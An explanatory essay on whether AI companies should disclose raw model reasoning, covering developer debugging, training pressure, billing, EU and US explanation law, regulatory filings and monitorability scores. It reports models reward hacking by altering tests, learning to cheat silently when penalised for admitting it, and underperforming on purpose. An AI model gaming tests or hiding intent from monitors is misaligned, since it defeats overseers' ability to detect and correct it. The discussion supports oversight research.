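Google relied on this reason in May 2025, when it replaced the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro with summaries in AI Studio, its website for developers. It had removed the raw text from the API some months earlier. Developers protested in a thread titled *Massive Regression* on Google's forum.

Developers had been using the reasoning text to find out why the model failed. VentureBeat quotes one who could no longer diagnose problems, and another who now had to guess and got stuck in "incredibly frustrating, repetitive loops trying to fix things". Others had used the reasoning to improve their instructions to the model or to adjust agents that carried out long series of tasks.

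Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied in the thread that the summaries were "purely cosmetic", meaning that the model still reasoned in full and performed no worse. That was a fair reply to people who thought summaries had made Gemini less capable, but not to those who had lost a debugging tool. He also said that only a very small share of Gemini app users read the reasoning, and that summaries made the app a better product.

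Kilpatrick largely accepted the developers' case. He wrote that "the value is clear", that Google could explore bringing the raw text back to AI Studio, and that raw reasoning might one day become "a critical requirement of all AI systems". In the same thread, another product manager promised to warn developers before future changes and asked them to help Google get the summaries right. In November 2026, Google still offered cloud customers only summaries, according to its guide for them.

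Companies can reasonably hide the full reasoning by default because few users would read it, but that is a poor reason to make it unavailable. A button that opened the full version would not inconvenience other users. The few who read it could also help everyone else by reporting the errors they find.

Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked with Palod on the exam experiment, doubts that raw reasoning would help most people even if they read it. He told VentureBeat that DeepSeek R1 produces "30 pages of pseudo-English" for a simple planning problem. His "cynical explanation" for OpenAI's decision to withhold the reasoning was that people would notice how incoherent it was. In *What Is Reasoning*, a developer regrets that companies hide reasoning but agrees that its length and confusion are probably a good reason to keep it separate from the normal display. The LSAT experiment also suggests that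 raw reasoning may not help users, since people who read it in full solved fewer problems.

Developers need less from the reasoning text than a student does when deciding whether to trust an answer. If the text shows that the model misread an instruction, the developer can rewrite the instruction and run the model again. The text only has to suggest what to test, so it can be useful without being a complete or faithful account. The developers' evidence comes from their own reports rather than an experiment, but Google did not dispute those reports, even though it had an interest in doing so.

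### Showing it creates pressure to make it look good

This reason depends on how companies train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the task is to write a program that passes a set of tests, the model may instead learn to alter the tests so that any program passes. Researchers call this kind of shortcut reward hacking. The raw reasoning often reveals it, because the model may write something like "I can just make the tests pass".

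Penalising a model when its reasoning mentions cheating can train it to cheat without saying so. Suppose a model solves 30% of its tasks honestly but can always pass by cheating. It gets one point for each pass but loses that point if its reasoning mentions cheating. It then averages 0.3 points per task by working honestly, zero by cheating openly and one by cheating silently, so training will favour silent cheating.

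Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found this effect in experiments published in March 2025. While training a model on programming tasks, they used a second model to read its reasoning and penalised plans to cheat. A little of this pressure helped, but with more training the model learned to keep its intentions out of the text while still cheating. OpenAI concluded that developers should avoid applying strong pressure of this kind. The forum discussion *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* sums up this advice as a warning against "nice-sounding" reasoning.

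Google later found the same thing by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any product.

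| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who watched only the reasoning would have seen open discussion of shortcuts fall by 61% and might have concluded that the penalty was working. If the 26% rise in signs of shortcuts means 26% more shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number taken without any admission in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Most shortcuts were still admitted somewhere in the reasoning, so it had become less reliable but still had some use.

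Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run, although the comparison involves only two small runs.

Both studies strongly support a rule against training on the reasoning, but they give much weaker support for hiding it from users. Google already withheld raw reasoning from its customers, and the penalty still affected it. In the second run, Google solved the problem by changing what the training process had access to, while customers saw the same as before. In principle, a company could publish all of the reasoning and still keep it out of training.

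Companies may find that hard. If users could read the reasoning, some would give a good answer a low rating because of an offensive thought above it, and training on those ratings would discourage the model from writing such thoughts. Newspapers would print the worst examples, and managers would ask engineers to prevent them. In 2024, OpenAI assumed that it had to either train the reasoning to follow its content rules or hide it. Pachocki's more recent point about reasoning mixed with messages to people is similar, because OpenAI has to supervise text that people will read.

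However, Anthropic showed users Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw reasoning in 2025. People who read the reasoning may also push companies to disclose it. A commenter in the forum discussion argues that businesses would, at least in principle, prefer true reasoning that sounds bad to false reasoning that sounds nice, because true reasoning helps them spot mistakes.

Hiding the reasoning is best understood as a company's precaution against its own temptation to train the model to tidy it up. This makes sense if the company uses the reasoning to catch dangerous behaviour, but outsiders have to trust that it hasn't trained on the reasoning anyway. A public commitment not to do so, which an auditor could check against the training records, would protect the reasoning more directly.

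The precaution may also lose value over time, because OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this difficulty to stronger base models, some architecture changes, reinforcement learning, and training on model-generated text. None of these factors depends on whether customers can read the reasoning.

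### Paying for text they cannot read

Panfilov and colleagues found that hidden reasoning on programming problems was about five times as long as Claude's summaries. Anthropic bills for the reasoning and not the summary, so a customer who receives a 1,000-token summary may be paying for about 5,000 tokens. Customers cannot turn the reasoning off in several current models, including Claude Opus 5.5. O'Shei objects that users "pay for those tokens" and need them to trace what an agent did.

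The companies' best defense of charging for hidden reasoning is that customers are buying a better answer, and the tokens measure the computing power used to produce it. Hidden text costs as much to generate as visible text. People who pay an accountant by the hour don't usually expect every page of rough work.

Clients can ask an accountant why a job took so long, but a customer who can't read a model's reasoning can't tell whether it used 5,000 tokens on a hard problem or repeated itself for 4,000 of them. The company also earns more when the model writes more. Customers may not even get a summary. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* reports that the OpenAI models it used often returned an empty one. Anthropic lets customers limit their spending by setting a maximum number of tokens and choosing how much effort the model makes, but these settings don't show whether the money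 was well spent.

Paying for reasoning is, by itself, a weak argument for a right to read it. It is a better argument for an independently checked token count and some account of how the model used the tokens. The need for tracing is a stronger argument for a right to read the reasoning, and it would apply even if the reasoning were free.

### Which readers do the reasons apply to?

The table shows how far each reason justifies withholding the reasoning from three kinds of reader. A vetted deployer is one whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

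| Reason | The public | Vetted deployers | Independent auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Strong | Weak if a contract limits use | Weak |
| Dangerous passages | Strong | Strong for most | Strong, except for specialists |
| Private data and instructions | Strong for other people's | Weak for their own | Depends on safeguards |
| Few people read it | Supports a hidden default | None | None |
| Pressure to tidy the text | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

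The only reason that comes close to justifying secrecy from everyone is that some passages, a small part of what models write, are dangerous. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever reads them, so even an auditor should see them only if the audit requires it.

The risk of copying justifies withholding the full text from anonymous customers but not from every outsider. Copying takes a large volume of text, but a small allowance for each user may not prevent it, because 24,000 fraudulent accounts that each opened 100 full texts a month could collect 2.4 million. Companies would have to check deployers carefully before giving them access, because Anthropic found that copyists most often got in through programmes for education, security research and start-ups. A hospital with a signed contract is much harder to fake.

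Companies still face pressure to make the reasoning look better when the reader is an auditor. If a regulator fined them for objectionable reasoning, they would have the same motive to train it away as if newspapers printed it. An auditor can avoid creating that motive by judging what the model does and treating an incriminating statement in the reasoning as useful evidence, not as an offence in itself.

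The case for access is strongest for deployers who run agents. OpenAI says it has so far relied partly on raw reasoning to monitor its own models. O'Shei argues that customers need it for the same purpose, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following orders, and without it a bad process runs longer before anyone notices. A bank, for example, would know that its agent must never contact a borrower directly, and if it could see the reasoning, it could stop the agent before the message went out. OpenAI could monitor agents on its customers' behalf, but it would not know about a rule like this.

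## What must a person be told about an automated decision, and would a summary do?

A bank may be able to negotiate access to a model's reasoning, but a rejected loan applicant has no contract with the model's developer and has to rely on the law. EU and US law can both require the bank to give reasons for the refusal, but neither gives the applicant a general right to read everything the model wrote. In the loan example, the 4,000 words of raw reasoning would not have revealed the real reason.

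EU data protection law covers people, not companies, so a baker who is a sole trader has rights that a bakery company lacks. From here on, we assume the refused applicant is a sole trader.

### When EU law gives a right to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Companies may still make such decisions when a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

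Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and about its consequences for them.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it may not apply if a loan officer really examines the application and has the authority to disagree with the model. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, a credit score counts as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Our bank produced its own recommendation instead of buying a score from an agency, so the comparison isn't exact. But if its officers accept nearly everything the model recommends, the bank would struggle to argue that a person had made the decision.

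### A refused phone contract

The main ruling on what the explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as too great a risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that, according to the Vienna court that heard the case, suggested very good credit. Nothing she received explained why the operator had turned her down.

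An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK needed much more, including her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges that produced each value. The expert thought the company would also have to give her a list of scores the same formula had produced over a year, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU held instead that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in a way that is easy to understand. She must be able to tell which of her data the company used, because the main purpose of the explanation is to let her contest the decision. Giving her only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company cannot excuse itself by saying its system is too complicated to explain.

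The most important words in the ruling for reasoning models are "actually applied". An explanation of something the company did not do would fail the test, even if it were clear and plausible. The court said that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached its real assessment of CK, and that she was entitled to understand any difference between that assessment and the result it had told her about. This amounts to a legal requirement of faithfulness, which a summary does not meet if it accurately reports unfaithful reasoning.

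The applicant might be able to get the raw reasoning as personal data. Article 15 also entitles people to a copy of the personal data that an organisation is processing about them, and the CJEU said that CK could use her right of access to obtain the credit profile. A model's sentences about an applicant's debts and cash flow look like the same kind of data, but this is an inference, and a court might reject it or allow only extracts. The right would also help only if the bank held the reasoning in readable form. Our bank does, but a bank that used Claude would not.

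### When the company claims a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK anything more. Austrian law supported this argument, because it generally denied people access to information that would compromise a business secret. The CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person receives, though secrecy cannot justify telling the person nothing.

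A bank therefore could not meet its duty to explain a decision by saying that its supplier keeps the model's reasoning secret. The bank may be unable to hand over text it never received, but it can test the model without that text.

### Finding what would have changed the result

The CJEU also suggested explaining a credit profile by telling the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. It said the Vienna court could accept this explanation as sufficient, but did not require it. The suggestion resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017.

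To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a bank uses a points formula and approves anyone with at least 28 points:

points = 10 × monthly surplus in thousands of euros + 2 × years in business − 3 × debt in tens of thousands of euros − 6 if the address is in a certain district

The applicant has a monthly surplus of €3,000, five years in business, debts of €40,000 and an address in that district. The total is 30 + 10 − 12 − 6 = 22 points, six short of the required 28. Any one of the four changes in the table would have added the missing six points.

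| Factor | Change needed for approval | Typical variation among applicants | Change ÷ variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly surplus | €3,000 to €3,600 | €1,200 | 0.50 |
| Years in business | 5 to 8 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Debt | €40,000 to €20,000 | €16,000 | 1.25 |
| Address | To any other district | No obvious measure | The bank must choose |

Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that produces the desired result. Euros and years are not comparable, so they divide each change by how much that factor typically varies (they use the median distance from the middle value) and add up the results:

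distance = sum of (size of each change ÷ typical variation in that factor)

By this measure, the smallest change is a higher surplus. If a program reported only the nearest counterfactual, the applicant would read, "We would have approved your loan with a monthly surplus of €3,600." This is true but omits the address. The bank must also choose the distance between districts, so it could avoid mentioning addresses by setting that distance high enough that a change of address is never the nearest counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, which would make the address harder to hide.

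A reasoning model has no points formula, so the bank would have to compare the results of many runs. If the model recommends approval in 15 of 100 runs on the original application and in 80 of 100 when only the address is different, the address is a material factor.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act has three relevant articles, each for a different group. Under Article 13, companies that supply high-risk systems must design them so that deployers can interpret the output, and must give deployers instructions for use. This could help the bank explain a refusal, but the applicant cannot demand the instructions.

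Article 50 is for people who interact with an AI system or see its output. It covers duties such as telling people they are talking to a machine and labelling deepfakes, but it does not require anyone to give reasons.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* lets a person affected by a decision obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It applies when a deployer makes the decision "on the basis of the output" of most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act. The annex includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

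In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) argue that Article 86 of the AI Act goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR. They think it covers any use of a system that could substantially influence the outcome, even if a person makes the final decision, because otherwise the new right would add nothing. But the Act's explanatory text refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output, so a court could read the right more narrowly.

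Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right (Article 86(3)). An applicant refused by a fully automated system would therefore normally rely on the GDPR. The deployer guide *EU AI Act Article 86* describes the two rights as cumulative, which is hard to reconcile with Article 86(3).

The applicant probably could not have used Article 86 in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the amended timetable reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in the annex, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

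Article 86 is not among the postponed rules, and the web page *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. However, the rules that make a system "high-risk" are postponed. In the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to member states while the Omnibus was still a proposal, officials said that Article 86 might therefore already apply but would "not yet have practical effect". The final regulation kept the same structure. The Commission's reading is convincing, but it is not a court ruling.

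Some applicants may have to wait even longer. The Omnibus confirms a grace period for high-risk systems already in use before the new rules apply, as long as their design does not change significantly. A bank with an older, unchanged system might argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 even in 2028. That argument would be weaker for a bank that regularly replaced its model with a newer one.

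Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Its rule on marking AI-generated content gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply.

The Omnibus did not change the GDPR's right to an explanation. Other parts of the wider Digital Omnibus package are still before legislators and could change the GDPR. In its article *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the security consultancy usd expects an agreement on them in the first half of 2027.

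### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law addressed this more directly, long before reasoning models existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must either give its specific reasons, including the principal ones, or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not score enough points.

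US law protects companies too. A business with revenue of up to $1 million a year has broadly the same rights as a consumer, while a larger business has to ask for the reasons in writing. An incorporated bakery could therefore demand an explanation, which it would have no right to under the GDPR.

The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repaying a loan. The commentary does not set a number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

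Under the commentary, lenders that use scores can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. In the earlier example, suppose those applicants average 33 points for surplus, 12 for years in business, −15 for debt and −2 for address, which adds up to 28. The refused applicant has 30, 10, −12 and −6. The biggest shortfall is four points for address, followed by three for surplus and two for years in business, while the debt score is three points better than average.

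The American notice would therefore list the address first, whereas the nearest counterfactual would mention only the surplus. Both describe the same formula correctly, but the notice compares the applicant with people who were approved, while the counterfactual gives the easiest way to get a different result. A regulator that asked for "the decisive factors" without naming a method could receive either answer.

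Naming the address in the notice would not make using it lawful. If the address served as a proxy for race, the applicant might also have a discrimination claim, and the notice would help them discover it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars. In the first, from 2022, it stated that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In the second, from 2023, it warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on a standard checklist if that item did not reflect the real reason. Guidance is easier to withdraw than a regulation, and the Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should confirm that a circular still stands before relying on it. Losing these two would make enforcement less predictable, but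 lenders would still have to give accurate reasons under the Act and Regulation B.

### Colorado's new law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to tell people the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision in areas such as lending, housing and employment. The state replaced it in May 2026, a few weeks before it was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law applies from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

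The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires less. If an automated system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how to request more information, such as the system's name and version and the types and sources of personal data it used. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

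The human reviewer must have enough information to understand the "principal factors used to generate the output". The statute does not require the company to tell the applicant what those factors are. By 1 January, Colorado's attorney general must issue rules that clarify the notices, and those rules could require more detail.

In Colorado, a deployer can withhold a trade secret if it tells the person that it has done so, whereas the GDPR requires the company to show the disputed information to an authority or a court. The weaker state notice may matter little for lenders, because federal law still requires them to give their principal reasons. A federal credit notice can also satisfy Colorado's rules if it contains what the state requires. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act places no equivalent general duty on employers and landlords, so the change from the 2024 law could matter much more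 to the people they turn down.

### Would the bank's texts comply?

The table applies each rule to the loan refusal. The last column assumes the bank has tested the model and can list the factors that changed its recommendation, including the address. The entries are inferences because the CJEU case concerned a credit score, not text from a language model.

| Rule | Raw reasoning | Reasoning summary | Tested list of decisive factors |
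|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, if the decision was automated | No: too long, and hides the effect of the address | No: omits the address | Probably, with a short account of the procedure |
| AI Act, Article 86, once it has practical effect | Probably not, for the same reasons | No: omits a main element | Probably, if the bank adds the model's role |
| Regulation B | No: does not identify the principal reasons | No: omits a principal reason | Yes, if specific and accurate |
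| Colorado, from January 2027 | No | No | Not by itself: the notice must describe the model's role and the applicant's rights |

The bank's one-line letter also fails under the GDPR and Regulation B because it omits the address. If the bank had found that cash flow was the only principal reason, nearly the same sentence could have been enough in the United States. EU law would probably still require a little more about how the bank used the applicant's data.

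The problem with the summary is that it omits the address, and the bank discovered this only by testing the model. A bank that sends applicants reasoning summaries without such tests is therefore taking a legal risk. The summary's length is not a problem, because at 800 words it is closer to what the CJEU wants than the raw reasoning is, and the bank could easily shorten it.

Suppose the bank wrote this instead:

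"A computer model recommended refusing your loan, and a loan officer accepted the recommendation. The model used your monthly surplus, debts, years in business and address. We would have approved the loan if your surplus had been €3,600 a month, or if your address had been in another district. You can correct your data, ask a person to review the decision, and challenge it."

This summary of the decision has a good chance of meeting the CJEU's standard, although a court might want to know more about how the model weighed the data. It is based on tests, and the bank could write it without quoting the raw reasoning. The applicant would immediately see what to dispute.

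The American answer would be more complicated if the loan officer had really made their own decision. When a person makes a credit decision, the reasons given must relate to the factors in the application that the person actually reviewed, according to the commentary on Regulation B. If the officer had studied the accounts and refused the loan because of cash flow alone, "insufficient cash flow" might be accurate even though the address had swayed the model. But the model's recommendation could have influenced the officer without their noticing, and it is unclear how far the lender would have to trace that influence. A lender that wanted to avoid mentioning the address would also have an obvious reason to say that a person made the decision.

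### Asking a chatbot a question

A user who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together has almost none of these rights. Nobody is making a decision about the user in the sense of Article 22, so the GDPR gives them no right to the logic behind the answer. They can request a copy of their personal data, which may include the conversation, but that right doesn't cover an explanation of the answer. Article 50 ensures at most that they know they are talking to a machine, and Regulation B covers only credit.

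Colorado's law excludes general chatbots if their terms of use forbid using them for decisions such as lending and nobody markets or intends them for that purpose. An everyday user may therefore see a reasoning summary only because the company chose to provide one, and the company can remove it without breaking any of the rules above.

A user may gain a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a chatbot to decide something about them. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether a bank would lend them money has no right to reasons if it answers "probably not". But if the bank's own chatbot asks about their income and then turns them away, the bank has refused them credit and may owe them an explanation.

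## What do regulators and auditors need to see that users do not?

A refused loan applicant wants to know why their own application failed, while a regulator needs to know whether the bank's model treats applicants acceptably in general, which no single explanation can show. Suppose an examiner runs 10,000 applications through the model twice, changing only the district in the address, and refusals rise from 3,000 to 3,600. The examiner can then see that the address affects the model's decisions, even if all 3,600 refusals cite weak cash flow.

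Regulators and auditors can also read material that companies have good reasons to keep from the public, such as trade secrets and other customers' data.

### What companies file in Europe

The most detailed rules are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter is for companies whose models are capable enough to pose "systemic risk", such as helping someone carry out a large cyberattack. Its drafters said in a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Signing the code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act.

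A company that signs must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and gives all the relevant test results. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. The company may redact only what national security law requires. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company can remove sensitive commercial information.

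The code also requires companies to let independent evaluators use their most capable released models free of charge and read the raw chains of thought, if available. The evaluators also get a version of the model with as few safety restrictions as possible. A company can skip this step for a model that is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

The Model Report must also cover developments that change the risks, and the code gives the example of a chain of thought that becomes harder for people to read. The code does not require a monitorability score, so TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) slightly overstates this provision when it describes the code as turning researchers' requests for monitorability reporting into a filing with a named recipient. Access to the reasoning is also less useful when a model such as GPT-6 Astra writes less of it.

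The Commission could not enforce the underlying rules in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, access models and order recalls, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

None of this would necessarily help an official investigating our bank. The chapter covers models, not the systems that other organisations build with them. Companies must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. They must also consider discrimination when they list other possible risks. But the AI Office's file on a model would not contain the bank's instructions or its applicants' data, so the bank's own regulator would have to run the test with the addresses.

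### What companies file in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law concerns catastrophes, such as an incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

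*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to publish its safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of its risk assessments. The developer may redact trade secrets and security information, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

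Developers must also report critical safety incidents. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The raw reasoning might be the best evidence of such deception, but the law does not require the developer to include it in the report. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk.

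New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced the law's original text, so descriptions from 2025 may be out of date. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it now resembles California's law, with the same thresholds and similar redaction rules. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, which is stricter than California's requirement, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

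| | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Main confidential filing | Full Model Report | Summaries of risks from internal use | Summaries of risks from internal use |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
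| Access to raw reasoning | For outside evaluators, if available | No specific duty | No specific duty |

New York's Department of Financial Services can also write regulations, so it may be able to ask for more detail without a new law. Large developers must register with it by 1 January, and in November the state's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a law of this kind too, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

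### A score for monitorability

Officials cannot read millions of reasoning texts, so they need a measure of how useful the texts are for oversight. The leading candidate is monitorability. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended that developers create standard tests for it, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, a company might go back to an earlier version if a model became harder to monitor during training. The paper makes no recommendation on whether users should see the reasoning, because showing it could create pressure to make it look safe.

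OpenAI proposed a score in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). A monitor, usually another language model, reads the reasoning and flags cases where it detects a particular behaviour. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, give the formula:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag.

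Suppose the address changed the result in 100 of 1,000 loan assessments. The monitor flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. Its true positive rate is 80% and its true negative rate is 810 ÷ 900, or 90%, so g-mean² is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 900 of the 1,000 assessments, but it would score 0 × 1 = 0. A monitor that flagged everything would also score zero.

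A regulator would need to see the true positive and true negative rates as well as the combined score. A monitor with a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 80% would also score 0.72, but it would wrongly flag 180 assessments instead of 90. The regulator would also need to know how common the behaviour is. If the address changed only 10 results in 1,000, the first monitor would correctly flag about 8 of them and wrongly flag 99 others, so only about 7% of its warnings would be correct. A bank could have someone review those 107 applications, but it could not sensibly reverse all the decisions automatically. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* acknowledges that nobody knows what level of monitorability is enough for safety in a given area.

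Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* why OpenAI measures monitorability instead of faithfulness. A model doing a long multiplication may use 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. Its written reasoning is not completely faithful, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow it. They also consider complete faithfulness hard or impossible to measure. This is a good argument when the reader is an overseer who can fill in some gaps, but it does not help an applicant who needs to know why they were refused.

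### How chance can distort the score

Many of these tests plant hints, as the faithfulness experiments did, and the testers first have to establish that a hint changed the model's behaviour. OpenAI runs each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without, then compares the results. Even if the hint has no effect, chance will make it seem to have one about half the time. The monitor then gets a lower score for failing to detect an effect that didn't exist.

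In April 2026 OpenAI described a correction that uses 18 of each set of 30 runs to decide whether a problem counts and the other 12 to calculate the score. A problem counts only if the apparent effect in the 18 runs is more than 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary by chance. If our bank's model refused a loan in 9 of 18 runs with the address and 4 of 18 without it, the problem would narrowly miss this threshold. Separate runs are necessary because chance results that made a problem count would otherwise also affect the score.

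The correction changed one of OpenAI's own findings. In a test of whether a monitor could spot a model underperforming on purpose, the monitor's score had seemed to drop late in training, but the model had largely stopped underperforming by then, so the monitor had little to detect. A regulator who saw only the original chart might have concluded that the model was learning to hide something.

### Competing scores

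Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a different measure in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). A language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything the person would need to reach the same answer. The leading models the researchers tested did well. They present the method as a way to supplement, not replace, tests with deliberately evasive models.

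*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses another formula:

score = share of affected decisions the monitor flags ÷ share the influence actually caused (maximum 1)

Suppose the bank's model refuses 30 of 100 applications without a certain address and 50 of 100 with it. The address caused 20 of those 50 refusals, or 40%. A monitor that flags 10 of the 50 refusals, or 20%, as caused by the address scores 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5. A monitor that flags all 50 gets the maximum score of 1, because this formula does not penalize false alarms. If that monitor also flagged every other case, its g-mean² would be zero.

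Companies that chose their own measure could make the same model look better or worse. The choice of test questions also affects the score. Xiong and colleagues found that reasoning was consistently harder to monitor on more difficult tasks, and that better performance did not reliably come with better monitorability. When they trained a small Qwen model on science questions, its monitorability fell sharply on tests of programming and deliberate underperformance. A regulator therefore could not assume that an earlier score still applied after a company retrained its model.

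Companies might also train their models to score well. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), training raised the detection rate on a set of programming problems from 1.4% to 37.4%, but it raised the rating on a set of difficult science questions only from 3.48 to 3.65 out of 4. Such training could make oversight easier, but it could also put the kind of pressure on the reasoning text that OpenAI has warned against.

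OpenAI has promised to publish monitorability results for its future leading models as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy, so OpenAI decides when the promise ends. It has released the code for g-mean² and most of the test data, but outsiders can repeat only some of its results because it held back tests that use private or restricted data.

### Can experts check on the public's behalf?

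As a compromise, experts could examine the reasoning in confidence and share their conclusions with the public. Most of the companies' reasons for secrecy apply only weakly to vetted experts, who can read trade secrets without publishing them.

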